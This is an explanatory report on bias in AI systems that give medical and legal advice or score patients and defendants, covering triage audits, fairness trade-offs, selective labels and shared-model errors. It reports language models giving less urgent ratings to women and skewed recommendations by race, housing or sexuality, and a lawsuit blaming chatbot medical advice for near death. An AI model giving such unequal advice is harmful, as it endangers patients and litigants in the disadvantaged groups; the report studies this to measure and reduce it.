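# Bias in AI systems that give medical and legal advice or inform life-or-death decisions

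## Decision support, chatbots and what counts as bias

People now use artificial intelligence (AI) in many decisions about health, liberty and safety. They ask chatbots whether chest pain needs an ambulance or whether to sign a settlement. Doctors consult software before they prescribe. Transplant services, courts and police forces use scores to help decide who receives an organ, who waits for trial in jail and who gets protection from a violent partner. Such software is called decision support. It gives a person a score, ranking, recommendation or answer to use in a decision that the person still makes. Its errors can lead to a death or the loss of a home, and they do not always affect groups equally. A system is biased when its advice or errors differ systematically between groups and the facts of the case do not justify the difference.

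### Three kinds of system

Consumer chatbots answer anyone who types a question. They run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and produce text. When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a health feature in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), it gave "How's my cholesterol trending?" as a typical question. It said the feature was intended to support medical care, not to diagnose or treat. Six months later, in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was beginning to open the feature to all adult users in the United States. It warned that ChatGPT can make mistakes and advised users to verify important information.

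People also ask the same chatbots legal questions. In *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But*, Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024) collected 33 realistic legal questions, some from a Reddit forum for legal advice, and showed them to 20 legal experts. In one, the police had used a lie detector to question an innocent person about a crime, and the person wanted to know whether a court would admit the result.

People often consult a chatbot about such a decision before any professional has heard of the problem, and only the user can overrule its advice. Users are a weak check because they asked the chatbot without knowing the answer. Someone who reads that their pain can wait until morning may never see the nurse who would have disagreed.

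Tools that advise professionals come in later, when a trained person is already handling the case. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses one called AI Consult, which Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. An LLM checks the clinician's notes in the background and returns a colour, but the clinician makes every final decision. Green means no concern. Yellow shows a bell that the clinician may open or ignore, and red shows a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

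US law exempts some software for professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the professional can independently review the basis of a recommendation and need not rely primarily on it. According to the Food and Drug Administration's summary page, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's existing policies still cover device software for patients and caregivers.

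The power to overrule an AI system is most useful to professionals who know enough to disagree with it. But doctors often turn to AI in areas where they lack specific expertise, according to Anupam Jena, who led a study of how 950,000 US clinicians used the AI reference tool OpenEvidence and was quoted in Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Professionals can also show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* cites work in which clinicians relied too heavily on a model and so carried its unfairness into their own decisions. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for hospitals, therefore says that the people who oversee a high-risk system need the authority and the technical means to adapt it or switch it off, rather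 than simply being present.

The United Kingdom matches donated livers to adult patients with a Transplant Benefit Score. For each patient on the list, the score estimates survival with the liver on offer and subtracts estimated survival without a transplant. It uses 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor, according to the *National Liver Offering Roadshow Presentation* of NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), which runs the scheme. The offer then goes to a named patient. Under NHSBT's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the surgeon may refuse the liver but may accept it only for that patient. A surgeon can therefore turn down a poor match, but has no chance to step in when the score ranks a patient too low, because that patient gets no offer.

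Courts and police forces use scores that predict outcomes other than survival, such as the chance that a defendant will miss a hearing or that a violent partner will attack again. A judge or an officer can normally depart from the score, while the defendant or the victim can only try to persuade them to. Many of these scores are statistical formulas without a language model, but this makes little difference to the question of bias. Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, count even an age limit for cancer screening as an algorithm, because any rule can put one group at a disadvantage.

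### Three forms of bias

The simplest form of bias is different advice for the same case. To test for it, a researcher gives a model a vignette (a short written case, real or invented) twice, once about a man and once about a woman. If the illness, blood pressure and wording are the same but the model recommends hospital only for the man, the difference has no medical explanation.

Another form of bias is a difference in error rates between groups. Emergency department triage, which sorts patients by how urgently they need care, is one example. Many US hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, which can leave a patient with a heart attack in the waiting room. Over-triage means rating it as more urgent than it is, which needlessly alarms the patient and takes staff and beds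 from someone else. Statisticians call a missed emergency a false negative and a false alarm a false positive. A system may be equally accurate overall for two groups and still miss emergencies mainly in one of them.

One error specific to legal advice is the invented citation. An LLM composes its answer from patterns in text, so it can produce the name, court and date of a judgment that no court ever gave, usually called a hallucination. A lawyer can look the case up before filing, but a self-represented litigant (a person who goes to court without a lawyer) may not know where to look, which makes a false citation more dangerous for them.

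People who write or speak differently may also get worse service, even from a system that never learns their race or sex. Chakradeo and colleagues give the example of scores that track bowel disease in children. Families with low health literacy tend to under-report symptoms, which lowers the child's score and may delay treatment. The formula is the same for every child, so the disadvantage comes from the input. Chatbots are more vulnerable to this problem than most software because the user supplies the entire case. The experts whom Cheong and colleagues consulted said that an answer should take into account the user's legal sophistication and the ambiguity of the question, among other things. This form of bias is also harder to identify in a test. A frightened person might forget to mention that the pain spreads to the left arm, while a calmer person with the same illness mentions it. A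 model that answers them differently may have used all the information it had.

A training set with few Black patients is a reason to suspect bias, but *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* uses the term "observed bias" only when someone has documented worse performance for a group.

### Equal treatment and equal error rates

Equal treatment requires that the same facts lead to the same output, whoever the patient is. Equal error rates require that the system miss the same share of true emergencies and raise the same share of false alarms in every group. A system can meet either standard without meeting the other.

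Troponin shows how. It is a protein that leaks into the blood when heart muscle suffers damage, and hospitals use it to diagnose heart attacks. Healthy men have higher levels than healthy women. In one widely studied test the upper limit of normal is 34 nanograms per litre for men and 16 for women. A hospital that applied the men's limit to everybody would treat all patients equally, and a woman with a level of 25 would count as normal although she was well above the healthy range for women. *Clinical Biochemistry of Serum Troponin* cites a study of 1,126 patients with suspected heart attacks in which separate limits raised the share of women with a diagnosis from 11% to 22%, and the share of men only from 19% to 21%. The equal rule had left out half the women whom the separate rule would catch. (How many of those extra diagnoses mattered to the patient is another question, since the limit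 itself helps to define the disease.)

Young and Matthews (2026) found the opposite case in an LLM. For *EQUITRIAGE*, they took records from a Boston emergency department, swapped the patient's gender and a matching first name, and asked five models for a severity rating. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, gave the less urgent rating to the version about a woman 2.15 times as often as to the version about a man. Yet when compared with real hospital admissions, its ratings were almost equally well calibrated for both sexes, with a gap of only 0.013. Calibration means that a score corresponds to the same risk in every group, so that 10% means 10 in 100 for all. A hospital that checked only calibration would have missed the model's unequal treatment of otherwise identical cases.

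When an outcome is more common in one group than another, a system cannot satisfy all the main statistical measures of fairness at once, except in special cases, so people must decide which measures matter more, whatever software they choose.

### When a difference by sex or age is justified

Good medical advice sometimes depends on a patient's sex or other attributes. Doctors in Europe estimate the ten-year risk of heart disease with a score called SCORE2, which has separate versions for men and women because their risks differ. Pregnancy changes what abdominal pain may mean. Young and Matthews therefore excluded obstetric cases from their study and did not swap the patient's gender in 22 other sex-linked cases, since giving both sexes the same answer in those cases would make a model worse. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) specified in advance which direction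 of difference a clinician could defend for each patient attribute and medical task. Doing this in advance matters because it is easy to think of a medical excuse for a disparity after seeing the result.

A biological difference makes separate rules reasonable but does not guarantee that they help. The international definition of a heart attack recommends separate troponin limits for the sexes, but *Prognostic Value of High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin in Women* describes twenty years of conflicting findings on what they add. The largest piece of evidence is a trial of 48,282 patients in ten hospitals, reported in *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome*. A more sensitive test with separate limits found heart damage in 42% more women and 6% more men. Among women with heart damage, the share who had another heart attack or died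 of heart disease within a year did not clearly improve (18% before the change and 17% after it). Part of the reason may be that the trial changed the test but not the treatment that followed. Women with heart damage remained much less likely than men to have a procedure to reopen their arteries (15% against 34%) or to receive statins (16% against 26%).

A statistical difference between racial groups may not justify using race in a prediction. A US score from 2007 estimated whether a woman who had once had a caesarean could safely give birth vaginally, and it predicted less success for African American and Hispanic women. The difference was present in the data, but Chakradeo and colleagues say it probably reflects social causes such as income and insurance. They report that relying on the score disproportionately steered these women towards further surgery. Its developers removed race in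 2021. Leaving race out is not always safe either. Chakradeo and colleagues also report that breast screening in the United States would have to begin ten years earlier for Black women to reach similar detection rates.

Disputes about age are often about what a score should aim to achieve. The UK liver score includes the patient's age because it affects expected survival. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient groups nonetheless asked for a review of how much weight age is given, and wanted quality of life to count too. Someone can accept every number in the formula and still think that years of survival are the wrong thing to maximise.

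In legal advice, the law has to justify any difference in how people are treated. In most common-law countries a minor can cancel many contracts that would bind an adult, so the right advice for a 16-year-old differs from the right advice for her mother. A US employer who wants a worker aged 40 or over to give up age-discrimination claims in a severance deal must allow at least 21 days to consider it. A chatbot that gave a 52-year-old the same advice as a younger colleague, without mentioning this period, would advise her badly. Advice should also take pregnancy into account where employment law gives pregnant workers special protection. No such rule justifies suggesting a lower settlement figure to a client because of a foreign name.

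### How a counterfactual audit works

Most tests of chatbots for bias are counterfactual audits, in which researchers give a model the same case many times and change one detail. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) has a typical design. The model first rates each vignette with no added context, which gives a baseline. The researchers then add a single phrase, for instance about the patient's race, insurance or housing, and the model rates the case again. The researchers instruct the model to consider only clinical severity, so any shift from the baseline shows sensitivity to the phrase. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the decision changes.

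A flip rate means little by itself, because LLMs pick their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 16 invented cases ten times each, unchanged. The noise floor, the share of pairs of runs that disagreed, was 8.7% overall. It was 2.2% for the decision to move a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for a warning about addictive drugs, for which the model had no criteria. One patient with clear signs of heart trouble went to intensive care in one run but not in the next. Researchers can switch off the random choice of words, as the triage audit did. This removed the disagreement in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own machines, but a model they reached over the internet still gave inconsistent answers.

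The arithmetic has an awkward consequence. Suppose a model recommends intensive care for a man with probability *p*₀ and for an otherwise identical woman with probability *p*₁. Two runs about the man disagree with probability 2*p*₀(1 − *p*₀), and likewise for the woman. For one run of each, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

expected flip rate = average of the two noise floors + (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

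If a model recommends intensive care for the man 40% of the time and for the woman 30% of the time, the noise floors are 48% and 42%, which average 45%, and the expected flip rate is 46%. The ten-point gap in access to intensive care raises the flip rate only one point above the average noise floor, a difference few studies could detect. A flip rate no higher than the noise floor is therefore poor evidence of fairness. The direction of the flips is better evidence, because random flips go against men and women about equally often. A large surplus in one direction, like the one Young and Matthews found with DeepSeek, points to bias.

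### What each kind of evidence can show

An audit shows how a model behaves on its test cases. It isolates a cause better than any other method, but it doesn't show whether real users describe their symptoms as the vignettes do, or whether anyone acts on the answer. To find out, researchers run experiments in which they record what people ask the system, what they understand and what they decide.

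Records from hospitals and courts show what happened to real people, but the groups in them usually differ in many ways, so a gap in outcomes may have causes other than the software. Even when the software behaves well and people use it well, outcomes may not measurably improve. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits in Nairobi with and without AI Consult. Several of them work at OpenAI, which supplied the tool's model. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. When the clinics telephoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so a real benefit could easily go undetected in these figures.

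Lawsuits show how badly things can go for one person, which averages obscure. In July 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on a plaintiff named Winters, who blames ChatGPT's medical advice for nearly dying and for losing a job and a home. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that a chatbot is rarely the only factor in a medical decision. Even if the court accepts every allegation, the case cannot establish how often such harm occurs, because nobody has counted the users who followed similar advice and recovered, or those who were harmed and never sued.

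## Why high stakes make unequal errors more dangerous

A chatbot that recommends worse films to women than to men is biased, and so is one that is slower to recommend hospital to women. Most people would worry more about the second, partly because a missed heart attack does more harm than a bad film. The stakes also determine how small an error is enough to change a decision. Some errors recur at every doctor or court a person turns to, and some are discovered too late to correct.

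### The decision threshold

A triage system has to turn a risk into advice. Suppose a caller has a probability *r* of having a true emergency. A false alarm costs C_FP and a missed emergency costs C_FN. On average, going to hospital costs (1 − *r*) × C_FP and staying at home costs *r* × C_FN. Hospital is therefore the better advice when

*r* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Medicine has long used this reasoning. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives the level of risk above which a doctor should test a patient, and the higher level above which the doctor should treat without testing. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), which takes chemotherapy as its example, writes the threshold as 1/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the number of false alarms that together do as much harm as one missed case. If a missed emergency does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%.

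Now suppose a model estimates every woman's risk at half its true value but estimates men's risk correctly. A man with a true risk of 1.5% is sent to hospital, while a woman with the same risk is scored at 0.75% and stays at home. Women therefore need a risk of 2% to receive the advice that men receive at 1%. Among 10,000 women with a true risk of 1.5%, 150 have an emergency and all of them stay at home, which is as bad as 14,850 false alarms. Sending all 10,000 to hospital would have produced 9,850 false alarms. The model's error therefore adds harm equivalent to 5,000 false alarms, or about 50 missed emergencies.

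The same twofold error does little harm in an app that recommends moisturiser. Suppose that going without a useful cream is as bad as buying a useless one, so the threshold for recommending it is 50%. A woman with a 75% chance of benefiting gets a score of 37.5%, so the app doesn't recommend the cream. Among 10,000 such women, 7,500 go without a cream that would have helped, whereas recommending it to all of them would have wasted 2,500 tubes. The net loss is again equivalent to 5,000 false alarms, but each false alarm here wastes only a tube of cream. The loss is also spread over thousands of people, while the harm in the hospital example falls on 150.

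The risk threshold at which advice changes depends on how harmful one type of mistake is relative to the other, while the damage done depends on the absolute harm of each. When one mistake is much more harmful than the other, decisions become sensitive to very small errors in the risk estimate. If the threshold is 1%, underestimating risk by 0.75 percentage points changes the advice for everyone with a true risk between 1% and 1.75%. If the threshold is 50%, the same error changes the advice only for people between 50% and 50.75%, and a tester would probably not notice it.

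Someone also has to decide how much worse one kind of error is than the other. For scores that predict reoffending, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that a false negative is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false positive. The lower figure implies a threshold of 28% for counting a defendant as dangerous, and the higher one a threshold of about 6%, so a defendant with a 15% risk counts as dangerous only under the higher estimate. The old legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies a threshold of 91%.

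### When base rates differ

The base rate of an outcome is how common it is in a group. Chouldechova showed that when base rates differ, even a carefully built system makes unequal errors of some kind. The proof, which came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs four quantities for each group:

- *p*, the base rate;
- the false negative rate (FNR), the share of true cases that the system misses;
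- the false positive rate (FPR), the share of people who are not cases but whom the system flags anyway;
- the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who are true cases.

In a group of *N* people, the system rightly flags *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR) and wrongly flags *N* × (1 − *p*) × FPR. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of wrong flags to right ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing the second expression by the first, setting the result equal to this ratio and solving for the false positive rate gives

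FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor on the right side of the equation differs, so their false positive rates must differ. The table shows this for two groups of 3,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| True cases | 1,500 | 900 |
| True cases the system flags (FNR 30%) | 1,050 | 630 |
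| People it flags wrongly (PPV 60%) | 700 | 420 |
| People who are not cases | 1,500 | 2,100 |
| False positive rate | 46.7% | 20.0% |

The system catches 70% of cases in both groups, and 60% of the people it flags in each group are cases. But it wrongly flags nearly half of the people in group A who are not cases, compared with a fifth in group B. If a flag leads to detention, an innocent person in group A is more than twice as likely to go to jail as an innocent person in group B.

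A designer can change which form this inequality takes but can't remove it. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 20% while a flag still means a 60% risk, the system would have to miss 70% of the true cases in group A. It could instead have a 20% false positive rate and a 30% false negative rate in both groups. A flag would then mean a 78% risk in group A and a 60% risk in group B, and a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the two groups differently. Chouldechova thinks equal error rates may still be the best option in some settings. One way to achieve them is to use a different cutoff for each group, which means treating people with the same score differently.

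Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores between 0 and 1. They asked for calibration within each group, for true cases to have the same average score in both groups, and for everyone else to have the same average score in both groups. A short proof, close to one that Smola and Smola (2026) give in *The Pokémon Theorem*, needs only averages. Call the average score of true cases *x* and that of everyone else *y*. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal to its base rate, so

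*p*₁ = *p*₁*x* + (1 − *p*₁)*y* and *p*₂ = *p*₂*x* + (1 − *p*₂)*y*.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives *p*₁ − *p*₂ = (*p*₁ − *p*₂)(*x* − *y*). If the base rates differ, *x* − *y* must equal 1, which requires every true case to score 1 and everyone else to score 0.

The theorem therefore has two exceptions, equal base rates and perfect prediction. Chouldechova's identity also allows a third case, in which a system never raises a false alarm, so its false positive rate is zero in both groups, and it can still miss the same share of cases in each. Real triage and bail tools are far from meeting any of these conditions. Replacing the software with a person does not help either, because Kleinberg and colleagues' result applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgment.

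The most practical objection is that nobody needs exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed small gaps between groups and found, in theory and on five real datasets, that many models could then roughly satisfy all three of Chouldechova's criteria. The example in the table supports this. If group A has a PPV of 65% and an FNR of 35%, and group B has a PPV of 55% and an FNR of 25%, the false positive rates become 35% and 26%. A single gap of 27 points is replaced by three gaps of about ten points or less. That might be good enough for a school offering tutoring to struggling pupils, an example Bell and colleagues discuss. In an emergency department, a ten-point gap in the false negative rate means that for every 1,000 emergencies in each group, 100 more are missed in one group than in the other. High stakes shrink the gaps that people can reasonably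 tolerate, which leaves less room for compromise between the criteria.

Better prediction helps more. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) shows that, for scores calibrated for the population as a whole, a weighted sum of the miscalibration between groups and the two differences in average scores equals the model's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the outcome falls on the groups. In the example above, group A makes up 62.5% of true cases and 41.7% of everyone else, so the multiplier is the difference, 0.208. Halving the mean squared error halves the total. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only shift unfairness from one form to another, and one that reduces accuracy adds to the total. But the terms can be positive or negative, so a small total may hide two large inequalities in opposite directions.

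A hospital also cannot establish that a system is fair by testing for more kinds of fairness. Smola and Smola prove that when the data of two groups differ, a system can pass any finite list of such tests and still fail another. That failure may not matter, however, because the test may measure a difference that nobody minds.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulated groups with base rates of 50% and 30% and found a gap in error rates at every threshold. It suggests choosing a fairness measure based on how the system will be used. Equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for detention. A doctor who applies one threshold to a score needs calibrated scores. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) accounts for the harm of errors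 through net benefit, a standard measure of clinical models. Net benefit counts the patients a model rightly treats and subtracts those it wrongly treats, with each wrongly treated patient weighted by *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the threshold. At a threshold of 1%, one rightly treated patient offsets 99 wrongly treated ones. But a policy of treating nobody has a net benefit of zero in every group, even if one group has far more of the disease. The paper's version therefore also counts the share of each group that is free of the disease, so that the result reflects a group's existing disadvantage.

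### Where unequal errors come from

Risk scores are often less accurate for one group than the data allow. A common cause is a proxy label, which is a measurable quantity that a model learns to predict instead of the one that matters. One widely used US algorithm predicted the cost of patients' care instead of how ill they were. Scores for reoffending usually predict arrest, and Chouldechova notes that US police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Suppose that 30% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch 60% of offenders in one group and 30% in the other. The records then show base rates of 18% and 9%. A score that fits these records is calibrated for arrest but misstates the risk of reoffending. The difference in base rates that seemed to make equal errors impossible comes from policing in this example.

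Unequal errors also arise when a model has little data on some groups. A model that minimises its average error fits the majority best. Suppose a symptom means a 4% risk of serious illness in a group that makes up 90% of patients and a 1% risk in the remaining 10%. A model that doesn't distinguish the groups learns a risk of 3.7%, which is nearly right for most people and almost four times too high for the rest. Having few cases from a group also makes these errors hard to detect. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) advise in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that if about 1% of cases end in serious harm, a hospital must review around 1,000 cases to expect ten such events, which is barely enough to detect a problem. If a minority makes up 5% of patients, the hospital must review 20,000 cases to expect ten events in that group.

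Past decisions can also hide the outcomes a model needs to learn from, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from laboratory testing, diagnosis, child welfare and policing. Suppose 1.5% of men and women with a certain kind of chest pain are having a heart attack, and doctors test all the men but only half of the women, chosen at random. If the hospital records every untested patient as healthy, its data will show a risk of 1.5% for men and 0.75% for women. A model trained on these data would make the same error as in the first example and send women home, yet it would appear perfectly calibrated when checked against the same records.

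A later examination might reveal an untested patient's state of health, but in bail decisions the missing outcome never occurs. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that if a judge detains a defendant, nobody can observe whether that person would have missed a hearing or committed a crime. Measuring fairness only among people who were released can therefore give the wrong answer. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies ways of filling the gap with a second model that predicts the unseen outcomes, but that model also needs outcome data to learn from. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here. Such corrections typically give extra weight to people whose outcomes are known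 and who most resemble those whose outcomes are not, but if judges detain every defendant of a certain kind, there is no released defendant of that kind to count. The paper proposes learning from the decisions themselves where experts consistently agree. This helps if the experts are right, but it would also preserve a prejudice that they all shared.

Language models can also learn errors from their training text. Amoei and colleagues warn that an LLM trained on medical writing may absorb the mental shortcuts that mislead clinicians. If doctors attribute women's chest pain to anxiety more readily than men's, a model trained on their notes can learn to do the same, even if no one mislabelled a case.

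### When everyone relies on the same model

If three doctors each miss 10% of emergencies and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss the same emergency is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If all three follow one model that misses 10%, they all miss the same 10%. Out of 10,000 emergencies, the number that all three miss rises from 10 to 1,000, although no doctor has become less accurate. If each doctor independently catches half of the model's misses, the number is 125.

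Shared errors can also increase the number of people harmed by a gap between groups. Suppose that doctors, or the model, miss 5% of emergencies in men and 15% in women. Among 10,000 men and 10,000 women with emergencies, three doctors who err independently would all miss about 1 man and 34 women, who would get no help. With one shared model, 500 men and 1,500 women would get no help. That is 3 times as many women as men, compared with 27 times as many with independent doctors, but the difference between the number of women and men left without help grows from about 33 to 1,000.

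Economists and computer scientists call reliance on one system algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would, because its failures are correlated. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) raises the same concern about courts and other legal bodies that adopt the same tool. An appeal offers little protection if the higher court's software makes the same mistake as the lower court's.

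A second model may not provide an independent check. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 LLMs on over 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. This agreement was higher among more accurate models, even those made by different companies. A user who checks one chatbot against another may therefore mistake a shared error for confirmation.

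But the figure of 0.1% makes human doctors look better than they are, because their mistakes are not independent either. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared two dermatology models and two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions with biopsy results. Both pairs were right together and wrong together more often than they would have been if their errors were independent, and this effect was stronger for the dermatologists. The models' pattern varied with skin colour, while the dermatologists' did not vary significantly. On the darkest skin, the rate at which both models failed was 8.2% above the rate expected from independent errors, and on the lightest it was 1.5% below. The study shows that such a disparity can arise, but it is weak evidence about today's systems because it tested only two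 models, both now old.

Some cases are hard for AI systems and physicians alike. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI systems on 150 invented consultations in Polish. The systems' individual error rates ranged from 18% to 33%, so if their errors were independent, all five would be expected to fail together on about 0.15 cases. They failed together on eight, and in seven of those, every physician who took the case also gave the wrong diagnosis. The company behind one of the systems ran the study, and the official answer to an invented case may be debatable, but the overlap suggests that much of what looks like monoculture is due to the difficulty of the cases. A patient with such a case gains little by turning to a human for a second opinion.

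A doctor may still be a better check on a model than another model is. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 vignettes in which the errors of physicians and LLMs overlapped less than those of different LLMs. But this advantage is easily lost if the model sees the clinician's answer first. In a sample of 58 cases from a trial, an LLM included every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, but in only 3% when it answered first. Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgment before they see the model's, and that each hospital measure how often the two fail on the same patient. In their worked example, clinicians err in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If these errors were independent, they would coincide in 0.71% of cases, so an observed rate of 1.5% would mean that the second reader is a weaker check than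 the separate error rates suggest.

There is evidence that AI can also make people's errors more independent. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from scans. In one, novices who had AI help with earlier cases were more accurate and made fewer shared errors when they later worked without it. But in the other, AI help during training led to more shared errors than help during the diagnostic task itself.

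*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), co-written by one of the people who first formalised the worry about monoculture, presents the strongest challenge to it. If employers with a fixed number of jobs all use one algorithm, they still fill every job, so the same number of applicants end up without one. The shared algorithm changes who misses out, which may or may not be worse for a particular group. It may also make discrimination easier to find, because there is only one ranking to inspect. Hedden and Raghavan accept that the worry holds if each employer hires everyone above a fixed score. The same distinction applies in medicine and law. The number of donated livers does not depend on how many algorithms rank the patients, so using a single score cannot by itself increase the number who go without. Triage has no such fixed number. If a chatbot tells one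 more person with a heart attack to stay at home, that does not help anyone else get theirs recognised, so a shared blind spot adds to the total harm.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

An error does less harm if someone corrects it in time. Toups and colleagues observe that a person whom one system fails can go elsewhere, for instance to a second doctor, unless every other system fails them too. In medicine, there may be only hours to correct an error. Amoei and colleagues cite an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable 795,000 people a year in the United States, though most of these cases presumably don't involve AI. Legal mistakes can also be final. A tenant who signs a settlement usually cannot reopen the claim, and a person who misses the deadline for an appeal may lose a good case. Releasing someone whom a court should never have detained doesn't give back the weeks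 they spent in jail or the job they lost.

Equal errors can cause unequal harm because people differ in their access to a second opinion. Suppose a model misses 10% of emergencies in each of two groups, and a second opinion catches 80% of those misses. If 90% of people in the first group get a second opinion but only 40% in the second group do, 2.8% of emergencies go uncaught in the first group and 6.8% in the second. The model would pass any test for equal error rates, yet the second group suffers more than twice the harm.

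This also weakens the case for using a single threshold for everyone. *Fairness On The Ground* shows that the best threshold is the same for two groups even if their risk factors differ, but that assumes that errors harm both groups equally. If an uncorrected miss is as harmful as 99 false alarms and a corrected one does no harm, the average miss is as harmful as about 28 false alarms in the first group and 67 in the second. The thresholds become 3.5% and 1.5%, so the system should send the second group to hospital at a lower risk. But if people in the second group have no insurance and a false alarm hurts them three times as much, their threshold rises to 4.3%, and the system would keep them at home at risks that would send the first group to hospital. That may be sensible advice to a person who faces the bill, but it is hard to defend as health policy, and the obvious remedy is to reduce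 the bill.

### Do high stakes make bias more likely?

High stakes make an unequal error more harmful, but they don't by themselves create one. The equations of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues don't include the harm an error causes, and they apply to film recommendations as much as to bail. A proxy label can mislead a model used to sell shoes, and biased text affects an LLM whether it is writing a poem or assessing chest pain.

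High stakes also affect the data a model learns from. Catastrophes are mostly rare, so there are few examples, and fewer still from small groups. People are also more likely to intervene when a case looks dangerous, which hides what would have happened otherwise. A shop can test recommendations on any customer, but no court will release defendants at random to collect better data. Irreversible errors can also go unrecorded. If a patient dies at home after reassuring advice, the developer may never learn of it, and the next version of the model will repeat the mistake. These are reasons to expect high-stakes systems to be more biased, as well as to do more harm when they are.

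A low threshold does not change the model's estimate, but it makes a small error in that estimate more likely to change the advice. Shared reliance and poor access to a second opinion do not change the model's error rate either, but they make an error more likely to reach the patient. These two factors matter most where stakes are high because people have built protections there that can be lost, such as second readings, appeals and referrals, while someone choosing a film has none.

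However, high stakes also attract scrutiny. Hospitals pay for biopsies to confirm what a skin lesion is, regulators ask for evidence, and injured people sue. Developers also have more reason to test a model on questions about heart attacks than on questions about moisturiser. Researchers cannot tell from theory whether this extra care outweighs the poorer data. They would have to test the same model on the same groups with both trivial and grave questions, and compare how unequal its errors are before weighting those errors by the harm they cause.

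## Medical tests that change only the patient's identity

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published one of the largest counterfactual audits of medical advice in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's identity, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. The models recommended mental health assessment for LGBTQIA+ patients at about six to seven times the reference rate. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes than for those with low or middle incomes. These differences remained after the researchers corrected for the large number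 of comparisons.

An earlier version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), shows how much the effect depends on the question. It used 500 invented cases, 23 identities and a control version that mentioned no identity. The models decided whether the case was urgent, which tests to order, whether to admit the patient and whether to assess the patient's mental health. The researchers measured how far each group's average answer differed from the control, on a scale from 0 to 100%. The average gap was between 0.7% and 2.3% for urgency, depending on the model, and no more than 2.4% for tests and admission. For mental health assessment, it ranged from 2.2% to 25%.

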